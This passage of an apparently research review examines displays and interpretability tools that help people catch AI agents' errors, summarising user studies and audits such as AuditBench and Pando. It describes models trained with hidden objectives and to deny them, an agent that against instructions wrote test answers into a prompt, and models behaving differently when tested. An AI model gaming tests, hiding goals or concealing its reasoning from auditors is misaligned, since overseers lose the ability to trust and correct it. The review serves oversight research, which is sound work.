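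The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the kind of information they would have relied on themselves. Several participants did not open all the screenshots that supported a claim.

Because the display with the requirements list left out the process, some people could not tell how the items on the list related to what the agent had done. But one participant ranked this display first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two displays suggested more confidence than the results justified.

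### The combined display

The researchers then added requirements and assumptions to the standard trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked one whose status was unknown, and a red cross marked one the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants so that an easier set of questions could not favour one display.

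Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the standard trace (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with the combined display (77.1%). This small increase does not show whether they caught more errors, because accuracy also depends on false alarms. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not report the two rates separately, so the rates below are calculated from their published averages.

With each display, participants judged 24 wrong answers and 24 right ones. The results for the combined display contain no case of anyone rejecting a right answer. All 24 right answers therefore count towards the 37 correct judgments, which leaves 13 wrong answers caught. For the standard trace, 13 catches and two false alarms would give the published total of 35. The average times confirm this:

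(13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 2 × 151.31 + 22 × 208.39) ÷ 48 = 232.87 seconds

The calculation multiplies the numbers of wrong answers caught, wrong answers missed, right answers rejected (false alarms) and right answers accepted by their published average times. With two false alarms, the result matches the published overall average exactly. With one it would be 233.67 seconds, and with three it would be 232.08. For the combined display, the same calculation with 13 catches, 11 misses and no false alarms gives the published average of 221.28 seconds.

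| Measure | Standard trace | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

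The gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, but the trial is too small to rule out an effect on catches. Even if every judgment were independent, the results would be compatible with the combined display raising or lowering the catch rate by up to about 28 percentage points.

Participants who caught a wrong answer did so about 41 seconds faster with the combined display. This is a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (g = −0.65, 95% confidence interval −1.54 to 0.12). The interval includes zero, so the display may not have saved any time.

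Confidence rose most when people missed an error (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88), which may matter more than the time saved. With the standard trace, people felt much less sure after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one, so feeling unsure was a useful reason to check again. With the combined display, they felt about equally sure in both cases, so that warning disappeared. However, there were only 11 misses with each display, and the interval barely excludes zero.

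Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. The researchers suggest that this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, where the display would have more influence on their verdict.

### Why the display reassured people

The researchers wrote the requirements and placed the ticks by hand, but they based the ticks on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A wrong answer could therefore come with a column of ticks, none of which was independent evidence. One participant said of the tick, "It just seems like it's 100% confident." The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence, but they did not test a version without them.

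People also tended to check what was easy to check. They redid sums and compared screenshots with the text, then missed an error elsewhere. They had more trouble judging whether the agent had looked everywhere it should have. Each of the 12 thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the search was complete.

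Fewer people than in the second study justified a mistake by pointing to a reasonable process. But the requirements could reassure people in much the same way. One participant accepted the results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, even though a requirement can make sense without the agent having met it.

The invoice case shows how this could happen in code review. A requirements list might include "American dates are read month first" and "British dates still work". Both would get a green tick because the agent reported that all 48 tests passed. The assumptions would be more useful if they included "The old test's expected answer was wrong." A reviewer who knows the British suppliers could reject that assumption at once.

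However, software would have to find such an assumption, and the agent may never have written it down. People did this by hand in the trial, so an automatic version could do worse. A designer could at least reserve green ticks for checks made by someone other than the agent. Nobody has tested whether that would reduce false confidence, but it would remove a misleading signal with little effort.

### Checking on the live page

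*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes another display, which lets users investigate for themselves. It reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. It highlights the relevant parts, and the user can change them. For example, an agent searched for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of nearby Detroit. A user can see the wrong place in the search box, correct it and get a new list.

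HANSEL is built around reviewer needs inferred mainly from records of agents' runs. Two researchers labelled each step in 96 runs by whether someone would need it to verify the answer, and only about three steps in 12 qualified. They also drew on the known shortcomings of logs and source links. This is a careful analysis of what a reviewer ought to need, but they did not watch any reviewers at this stage.

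In a test of HANSEL, 14 people each checked four answers with it and four with a display that gave the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the agent's full list of steps. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer rather than just reject a wrong one. The percentages imply these counts.

| Agent's answer | Right answer submitted with source links | Right answer submitted with HANSEL |
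|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants may have noticed an error without finding the right answer, so the true catch rates may be higher with both displays. HANSEL's clearest benefit was speed. People who submitted the right answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with source links.

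Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. This average includes both right and wrong answers, so it does not show whether people became surer of their mistakes. But some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted its answer without examining whether those steps were correct, the same habit that made the flowchart risky.

HANSEL also changed how people worked. People using it did half of their successful checks (23 of 46) entirely inside the display, compared with two of 42 for people using source links. Those using links often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, which is slow but independent. HANSEL's users started from pages that an AI model had selected. The model missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and a fault on a page it missed would be harder to notice.

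An empty display can be a useful warning, though. One agent named the bar nearest a Philadelphia museum from what it called domain knowledge, without looking it up. HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for that answer, but a written summary might read the same as usual.

A larger study found a clearer benefit from letting people interact with an AI model's work, but that work was written reasoning about maths problems. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) reports an error detection rate of 85.6% with an interactive graph and 73.5% with ordinary chain of thought, across 125 participants. A maths solution usually contains most of what a reader needs to check it, whereas an agent's record may lack the web page or test that would expose an error, and rearranging the record cannot supply it.

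### Displays tested on other outcomes

AgentGUI shows AI agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office, with tabs for their actions, files and use of time. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes no study of what users need, so the design seems to have come from the developers' own ideas. The researchers asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two finished runs. With AgentGUI, people took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. Without one person's score of 50%, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%.

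These questions were about facts such as which files the agent had produced, and the quiz included directions on where to look. In one of the four runs, the agent was supposed to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. Against its instructions, it wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, and scored 100% on those questions but 42% on new ones. This fault would have made a good test of oversight, but the accuracy score measures whether participants could find information about such a run, not whether they would have rejected the work.

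*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) took its four design requirements from published research. Vibe-GUIDE draws a map of what a program's parts do and how they connect, and highlights the parts the agent changes. Sixteen developers used a coding agent to extend a text-formatting library in three stages, half with the map and half with only a chat window.

Both groups understood the features they had built about equally well, with median scores out of 16 of 6.0 with the map and 5.5 without it. Developers with the map earned more of their points for explaining how parts of the program fit together and fewer for knowing where the code was. They also trusted the agent slightly less, with a median of 17 out of 20, compared with 18 for developers without the map. So a display that shows more of an agent's work does not always increase trust, although the groups were too small to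 be sure of the difference.

All 48 task attempts passed their tests, so the trial cannot show whether the map helped anyone catch a fault. The billing function that ignored refunds passed its tests too. All eight developers with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. One wanted to see diffs, and another wanted to write tests that the agent could not see. A map might help reviewers find code elsewhere that a change could break, a task Microsoft's developers rated as important and difficult. A trial could test this by planting a change that breaks code elsewhere.

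Hedwig is a coding agent that decides when to stop and consult the developer. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) based it on a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones. Hedwig uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to learn which changes need a check-in.

The evaluation used simulated developers. An AI judge decided that a cautious developer would want to review four of 11 operations. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, an existing coding agent given the developer's preferences as written rules, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer who wanted no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never asked. Each result comes from a single run, and Hedwig had already learned from simulated decisions.

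A developer who has to approve a change at a check-in may still miss a subtle bug if the screen does not show what is wrong. Hedwig's approach would therefore work best alongside a display that helps the developer decide whether to approve the change.

Two other teams began with interviews. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked 12 users of coding agents about recent examples, the reasons for their decisions and times when things had gone wrong. Their interviews came closer to the critical decision method than the other studies did, although they lasted only 40 minutes. Participants doubted agents' summaries of what they had done and preferred to see the actions and their results. They also wanted to know what caused failures, because logs usually showed only the symptoms.

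The resulting display, VibeTrace, shows how the steps of a run depend on one another and lets the user restart from any step. In a controlled study, people diagnosed errors better with it than with ordinary logs. This is encouraging, but diagnosing a failed run is a different task from noticing that a plausible result is wrong.

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers, some of whom left agents running for more than 19 hours. The interviewees wanted to know what the agent had decided, how its outputs fitted together and whether any of it served their original goal. For example, an agent might test only two of six families of AI models and discard partially correct answers. Either choice could change the conclusion, but a researcher would have to search hours of output to find it.

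Atlas shows such choices as a branching tree, including the options the agent rejected. Fourteen people rated the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding with Atlas than with a standard chat workspace. Those ratings alone are weak evidence that Atlas helps people catch errors, since participants in the Magentic-UI trial felt more confident without catching more errors.

### Where the needs came from

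None of these teams reports using cognitive task analysis.

| Display | Origin of the needs | What the trial compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined display for Magentic-UI | Watching and interviewing users | Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 with either display |
| HANSEL | Researchers' analysis of 96 runs, and earlier research | Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 28, against 17 of 28 |
| VibeTrace | Interviews | Diagnosis of errors | Better than with logs |
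| Atlas | Interviews | Users' ratings | Clearer and less demanding |
| Vibe-GUIDE | Published research | Understanding of the program | About equal |
| Hedwig | Survey | Check-ins with simulated developers | 4 of 4 needed, against 2 of 4 |
| AgentGUI | Design intuition | Finding information | Faster, and probably more accurate |

The disappointing catch rates therefore do not show that cognitive task analysis would fail. Ordinary users notice that long records are tiring to read, so they ask for something shorter, and the displays that followed tended to save time. Reviewers with a measured skill at catching errors might instead ask for proof that the agent's search was complete.

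Researchers could already test some designs, such as the summaries that Estes and colleagues propose. They could also test a requirements list that marks the items nobody has independently checked, which might help reviewers catch silent defects like those that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

A useful trial would not need to be very large. If a display raised the catch rate from 55% to 75% and the judgments were independent, researchers would need about 85 judgments of wrong answers per display for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Twenty-two people could supply these by each judging four wrong answers with each display. In the Magentic-UI trial, 12 people judged two.

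## Do displays of model internals catch more errors?

A display of the agent's record can repeat the agent's errors, as the green ticks in the Magentic-UI trial did. Signals from inside the model might expose those errors, but researchers have rarely tested this with people. Most of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that used such signals to investigate other models.

### What the tools show

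Besides token probabilities, an internals-based display can show three main kinds of signal.

*Feature attributions* score each part of the input, often by estimating how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. Suppose a model uses a list of details about a used car to decide whether to buy it. If the colour has a high score and the mileage a low one, a reviewer has reason to doubt the decision.

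*Activation readouts* turn activations into something a person can read. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, did this for six traits, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had a model write sycophantic responses and honest ones, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, in the space of possible activations. When a user sends a message, the software takes the activations at its last token, a, and computes a score:

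s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The score measures how far the activations a extend along the direction v, in multiples of v's length. If the network had only two activations, with v = (2, 0) and a = (3, 1), the score would be 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. After rescaling, a display could show the score as a bar labelled "sycophantic". The score is available before the model starts its reply, so a display could in principle give a warning before an agent acts.

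Other readouts produce words. A logit lens shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. An activation oracle is a second model that answers questions about the first one's activations.

*Sparse autoencoder features* come from a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, show a feature in a news classifier that activates on sports statistics. A display can highlight the words that activate a feature and add a short description. The interface in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a tool that recognises AI-written text. Software writes the descriptions, so each comes with a quality score.

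Even a clear description may not help a reviewer. In the invoice case, a feature for "date formats" would probably activate on a correct fix as well as on the faulty one.

### Earlier studies of people

Showing people how a model works does not necessarily help them notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model's predictions to estimate apartment prices. The predictions were the same for everyone, but only some participants could see how the model calculated them. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information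 to take in.

These models were simple enough for participants to see the whole calculation, which nobody can do with a language model. A display of a language model's internals has to be selective, which might reduce the overload but could also leave out whatever caused the error.

Technical training does not solve the problem either. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misused and relied too heavily on tools such as SHAP, a popular attribution method.

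Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant clue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). A model that reads X-rays might respond to a hospital's label in the corner instead of the bone. The researchers trained models to rely on such clues and tried three kinds of explanation, including attributions. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which clue to look for, especially if the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an irrelevant clue when it did not.

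The first result resembles the silent-defect experiment, in which people struggled to think of the right test. The second means that attributions can cause false alarms as well as miss problems. But these methods are older than today's activation-based tools, which could do better.

### People using activation displays

Only a few studies have shown activation-based displays to ordinary users. TalkTuner, an earlier interface, shows people a chatbot's internal estimates of their characteristics, such as age. Users said it made the chatbot more transparent, but their reports do not show whether they noticed more errors.

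In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half saw a chart of traits predicted from the model's activations. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they revised their instructions no more often than the other group and ended up with similar chatbots. The study also found no evidence that the chart helped them anticipate unintended behaviour.

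People with the chart reported more trust in their chatbots at the end, averaging 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for people without it. However, the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so the chart may not have caused the gap.

Hallucination, or making things up, was the trait most relevant to catching errors, but its score was the least reliable. The researchers had another model write instructions that called for different levels of each trait. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy, but only 34% for hallucination. Even so, the chart seems to have given one participant a useful warning. They had asked for honesty and saw on the chart that the model was not prioritizing it. "Then the bot presented false information," they wrote.

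The 2026 study was larger, with 246 participants. Each had two ten-minute chatbot conversations and rated the chatbot's traits after each one. In the second conversation, some participants had no chart, some had a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and others had a chart that changed after every message. With either chart, people's ratings were closer to the activation scores by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). The changing chart worked better than the fixed one.

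Participants without a chart also became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, while those with one did not. The chart group's result is encouraging because people in the Magentic-UI trial felt more confident in their mistaken judgments with the new display.

The main weakness is how the researchers measured accuracy. They compared people's ratings with the same kind of activation scores that the charts displayed, so a chart could raise measured accuracy even if its scores were wrong. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than one moment. But participants who combined many readings from the chart would still be relying on the kind of scores used to grade them.

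One participant described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative after every message, so the rating counted as a large error. But the replies read as supportive, so the participant may have been right. In the first session, when nobody had a chart, participants' ratings were further from the scores after the conversation than before it. Either people learn little about a chatbot by talking to it, or the scores measure something different from what they experience.

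The researchers checked the scores beforehand and found that they closely matched how strongly the chatbot was instructed to show each trait. This supports the scores in general, but an individual score in a real conversation could still be wrong. A study of oversight would need an independent measure, such as whether people with the chart reject more of a chatbot's false statements than people without it.

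### Auditing a model for a hidden goal

To test more directly whether internals help, researchers have trained a model to have a concerning goal or habit, then asked auditors who do not know what it is to find it. White-box tools let the auditor read or change the model's internals, while black-box tools work only through its input and output text.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring system that developers use in training. Three of the four teams discovered this, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

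This is some of the best evidence that internal access can help people, but it does not show how much the internals contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data, and that alone might have been enough. With only one team in the comparison group, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

Such exercises are hard to repeat because there are few expert auditors, and they cannot take part again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to attempt the same task. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined many agents' findings did so in 42%. Tools for reading internals and for searching the training data were both key to success. The researchers had used this task while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new one.

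### AuditBench

*AuditBench* covers many more hidden behaviours, 14 in total. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of them, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, or writing code that contains fixed answers to its tests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. These combinations produced 56 models.

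An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of nearly 12,000 investigations. It could chat with the model in every configuration. At the end of each investigation it made up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a helper model to write many varied prompts:

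- *Text completion* had the model continue a piece of text outside a conversation (58.0%).
- *User sampling* had it write what a user might say (53.2%).
- *Prefilling* supplied the first words of its answer (51.6%).

Without the helper, these methods did no better than chat. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools, and whether they helped at all depended on the model's training.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat |
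|---|---|---|
| Documents | Copying answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Copying answers that reveal nothing | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | The same, plus a penalty for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | The same, plus a penalty for confessing | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on average for any type of model. Honesty steering, which adds a direction to the activations to make the model more truthful, was the least successful tool and reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%. Models often reported problems they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

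Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One set of models expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy and found the bias. But the agent succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

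The model that wrote fixed answers to tests is a more relevant case for code review. The sparse autoencoder produced features closely related to the problem, about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not look for fixed answers. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool produces useful evidence but the agent does not use it well. A person who saw the same feature beside a pull request might also conclude only that the code was about programming problems.

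The comparison does not show whether internals contain less useful information than text. The best black-box tools had a helper that wrote new prompts, while the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle used activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. A helper might have improved these three as well. AuditBench also gives no false alarm rate, because every model had a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised.

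### What prompting alone would reveal

A white-box tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules and varied how truthfully the models explained themselves. In their illustration, a model that decides whether to break a safety policy receives ten details about the situation but uses only three: low oversight, no logging and high estimated risk. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third learned to give a false one, such as "because the user is unauthorised", and a third learned no explanation.

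An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In most conditions it also received either the model's own explanation or the output of one white-box tool. The table shows the share of decisions it predicted correctly. The margins of error are about ±2 percentage points.

| What the agent received besides ten examples | Models without an explanation | Models with a true explanation | Models with a false explanation |
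|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Basic attributions | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Attributions from relevance patching, a newer method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool when its explanations were true. When they were false or missing, attributions raised accuracy by about 3–5 points, and the other white-box tools made no reliable difference.

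Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the examples, V the explanation and W the tool's output. Then the best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the information, in nats, that W adds about the decision beyond what the agent already has. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If it only repeats what the agent could already infer, accuracy cannot rise.

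The same reasoning applies to an oversight display if Y is whether the work is faulty and the reviewer already has the diff and the record. Model internals can then improve a perfect reviewer's verdict only if they add information missing from both. Real reviewers overlook things, so even a redundant signal might help by directing their attention, just as moving a file to the top of a change did.

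Attributions worked best in Pando because they reflected which details affected the model's decision. They helped the agent identify the right details much more than they improved its overall accuracy, because it also had to work out the exact thresholds. The other tools Pando analysed mostly reflected which details were in the input, or carried little signal. For example, a feature that activates whenever a text mentions risk does not show whether the model used the risk in its decision. But the models were small and each followed a simple artificial rule, so larger models could give different results.

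### The results depend on the model

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism. Training a model to have a hidden behaviour can damage its other abilities, and this may affect which tools work on it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace reported retraining 80 of Pando's models with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more useful the logit lens tended to become. Some of Pando's disappointing results may therefore come from damaged models rather than poor tools.

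Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained medical models with one of three biases. Some tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and others to choose low doses for Asian patients. For each of 163 models, an AI auditor saw ten biased answers, questioned the model, and tried to describe its bias. The auditor could also use honesty steering, sparse autoencoder features, or a newer tool that turns activations into words.

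All three tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. The auditor was most successful with race overall and least successful with age, so access to model internals did not reliably help where the auditor needed it most. Without white-box tools, the auditor did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

The word readout for one question about an Asian patient included "minimal" and "minimizing" beside the mention of the patient's ethnicity. These words are a better clue than a general topic such as "medicine" because they link the ethnicity to the direction of the error. But in another model with the same bias, the readout for that question showed only the ethnicity.

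Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model to keep a secret can leave traces of the secret in its activations even during unrelated conversations, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't fit the topic. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied natural behaviours.

In one example, the model Gemma explains a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It states that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function can return anything up to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs to `a` and `b`, it did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names probably caused the mistake.

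An AI agent read conversations like this one and estimated whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of the tools tested (activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language) improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For example, a readout might include variable names and number ranges without indicating that one had led to the error in the other.

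### How auditing a model differs from reviewing its work

Most of these recent auditors were AI agents, and people might use the same tools differently. A person might notice that a feature matters when an agent ignored it, or might be more easily overwhelmed by a long list of features. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes struggled in ways that people would not, such as losing track during a long investigation, so it is hard to tell from their results which tools would help people. The tool-to-agent gap may also shrink as agents improve. AuditBench's investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

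The task also differs. An auditor looks for a tendency across many conversations and can keep asking questions until a pattern emerges, while a reviewer must decide whether one piece of work is faulty. Even if an audit correctly found that an agent tends to write fixed answers to tests, most of the agent's changes might still be sound. The reviewer would know what to check for but would still have to check each change.

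Faults can also occur without any hidden tendency. The agent in the invoice case may have misunderstood the request. Its activations might then look like those of an agent that is confident and correct. A display of them would give no warning, but the original test would still fail on the new code.

In the `randomNum` example, Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know why Gemma made the mistake, which is a reasonable use for internals. A reviewer who only needs to know whether the explanation is right can run the function until it returns 10 or 11.

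### The case for internals

Internals could still reveal problems that neither the work nor the record shows, such as an acceptable output that the model produced for a bad reason. For example, a model might recommend a low but defensible dose for an Asian patient without mentioning ethnicity in its written reasoning. A reviewer who checked the dose against the medical guidelines would find nothing wrong, but a readout of the model's internals might show that the patient's ethnicity had influenced the recommendation.

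Another example is a model that behaves well because it suspects that someone is testing it. If it never writes this suspicion down, its test results will look the same as those of a model that always behaves well. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic has used tools that read internals to look for such unspoken awareness in its own models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that examining a network directly might reveal rare errors with serious consequences, even if an auditor never tries the inputs that trigger them. The paper also suggests that a live dashboard could warn users when safety-related features become active.

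Internals might also reveal where an answer came from. In one case Karvonen and colleagues discuss, a calculator gave a model the wrong result, but the model reported the right one without mentioning the difference. A tool that describes activations suggested the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. A reviewer who saw only the record might have assumed the number came from the calculator.

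Internals are most valuable when no other evidence can confirm them. If a readout indicates that a model suspects it is being tested, there may be no independent way to check the readout. People then have to judge the tool by its performance on questions with known answers, which has been uneven. Karvonen and colleagues also found that an AI model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone in the calculator case and three similar ones.

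When problems are rare, most warnings can also be false alarms. Suppose an agent deliberately hides something in five of 1,000 outputs, and a warning based on the model's internals appears for 80% of those outputs and 5% of the rest. It would flag four of the five, along with about 50 sound outputs. A reviewer who rejected every flagged output would mostly be rejecting good work. The warning could still be worthwhile if it led the reviewer to look more closely and the possible harm was serious.

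A designer could make such warnings more useful by linking them to a test. If a readout suggests that ethnicity influenced a dose, the display could offer to rerun the question with only the patient's ethnicity changed. The reviewer could then compare the two answers without knowing what the activations meant. In AuditBench's successful cases, the agent similarly used clues from its tools to decide what to ask the model next.

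## What do direct comparisons of the two approaches show?

Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares a display based on cognitive task analysis with one based on model internals and counts the errors people catch. AuditBench compared tools that read internals with tools that read only text, but its auditors were AI agents. The closest experiments with people compare things that resemble the two approaches, such as source documents and confidence scores.

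### Improbable code and likely edits

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with a faulty solution that Codex, an early AI coding model from OpenAI, had written in 2022. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens that the model had given a low probability (below about 69%), and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. The programmers could run the supplied tests at any time.

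The display of likely edits highlighted whatever at least four of six other programmers had changed when they fixed each solution. It is only loosely a needs-based display, because the researchers recorded what programmers did with faulty code, not what they wanted to know. To keep the comparison even, the researchers set the thresholds so that both displays highlighted about the same amount of code, 203 and 205 characters across the three tasks.

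| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Supplied tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | Not applicable | 2.93 | 3.92 |

People finished sooner when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were (p = 0.003). The other differences in time could be due to chance, and so could the differences in tests passed. The time limit makes both measures harder to interpret. Programmers ran out of time in 70% of the tasks with no highlights or with improbable tokens highlighted, compared with 44% of those with likely edits highlighted. On two of the three tasks, everyone who finished in time passed every test, so the share of tests passed partly measures speed.

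Many improbable tokens were harmless. A model can choose among many reasonable names for a variable, so each gets a fairly low probability. In one task, the solution was supposed to write numbers in base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer. The probability display highlighted correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, while the likely-edit display highlighted only the zero. One programmer said the probability highlights were so frequent that they were "noise".

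The highlights on likely edits nearly gave the answer away. In practice, a team can't have six people fix an agent's pull request before a seventh reviews it. The experiment suggests that highlights save time when they are in the right places, and that token probabilities did not identify those places. It does not show that software could find the right places in new code.

Even the highlights of likely edits did not mark every fault in the base-7 solution. Deleting the extra zero made the code pass all the supplied tests, but it still mishandled one unusual input. Three of the nine people shown likely edits submitted code with this remaining fault, a similar share to the other groups (three of 10 shown improbable tokens and two of 11 shown no highlights). They submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for those shown improbable tokens and 7.5 for those shown no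 highlights. Highlighting one fault may encourage reviewers to stop looking for others, but only eight people submitted the faulty code, which is too few to show this.

Codex is long out of date, but newer evidence also counts against raw token probabilities. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examines the 10% of tokens in each program that the model was least confident about. Models were often about as confident in these tokens when the program was wrong as when it was right. On one benchmark, two of the models were more confident when the program was wrong. A display that highlighted only improbable tokens would not mark such faults.

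*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) looks for confidence scores that predict which tokens in a program need to change. The researchers label these tokens by comparing faulty programs with minimal repairs. In their example, the only token that needs repair is a `>=`. If such scores worked on unfamiliar code, a reviewer could have something like the likely-edit display without needing the six colleagues.

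### Evidence or an AI's verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind. People judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled 1,918 of these sentences.

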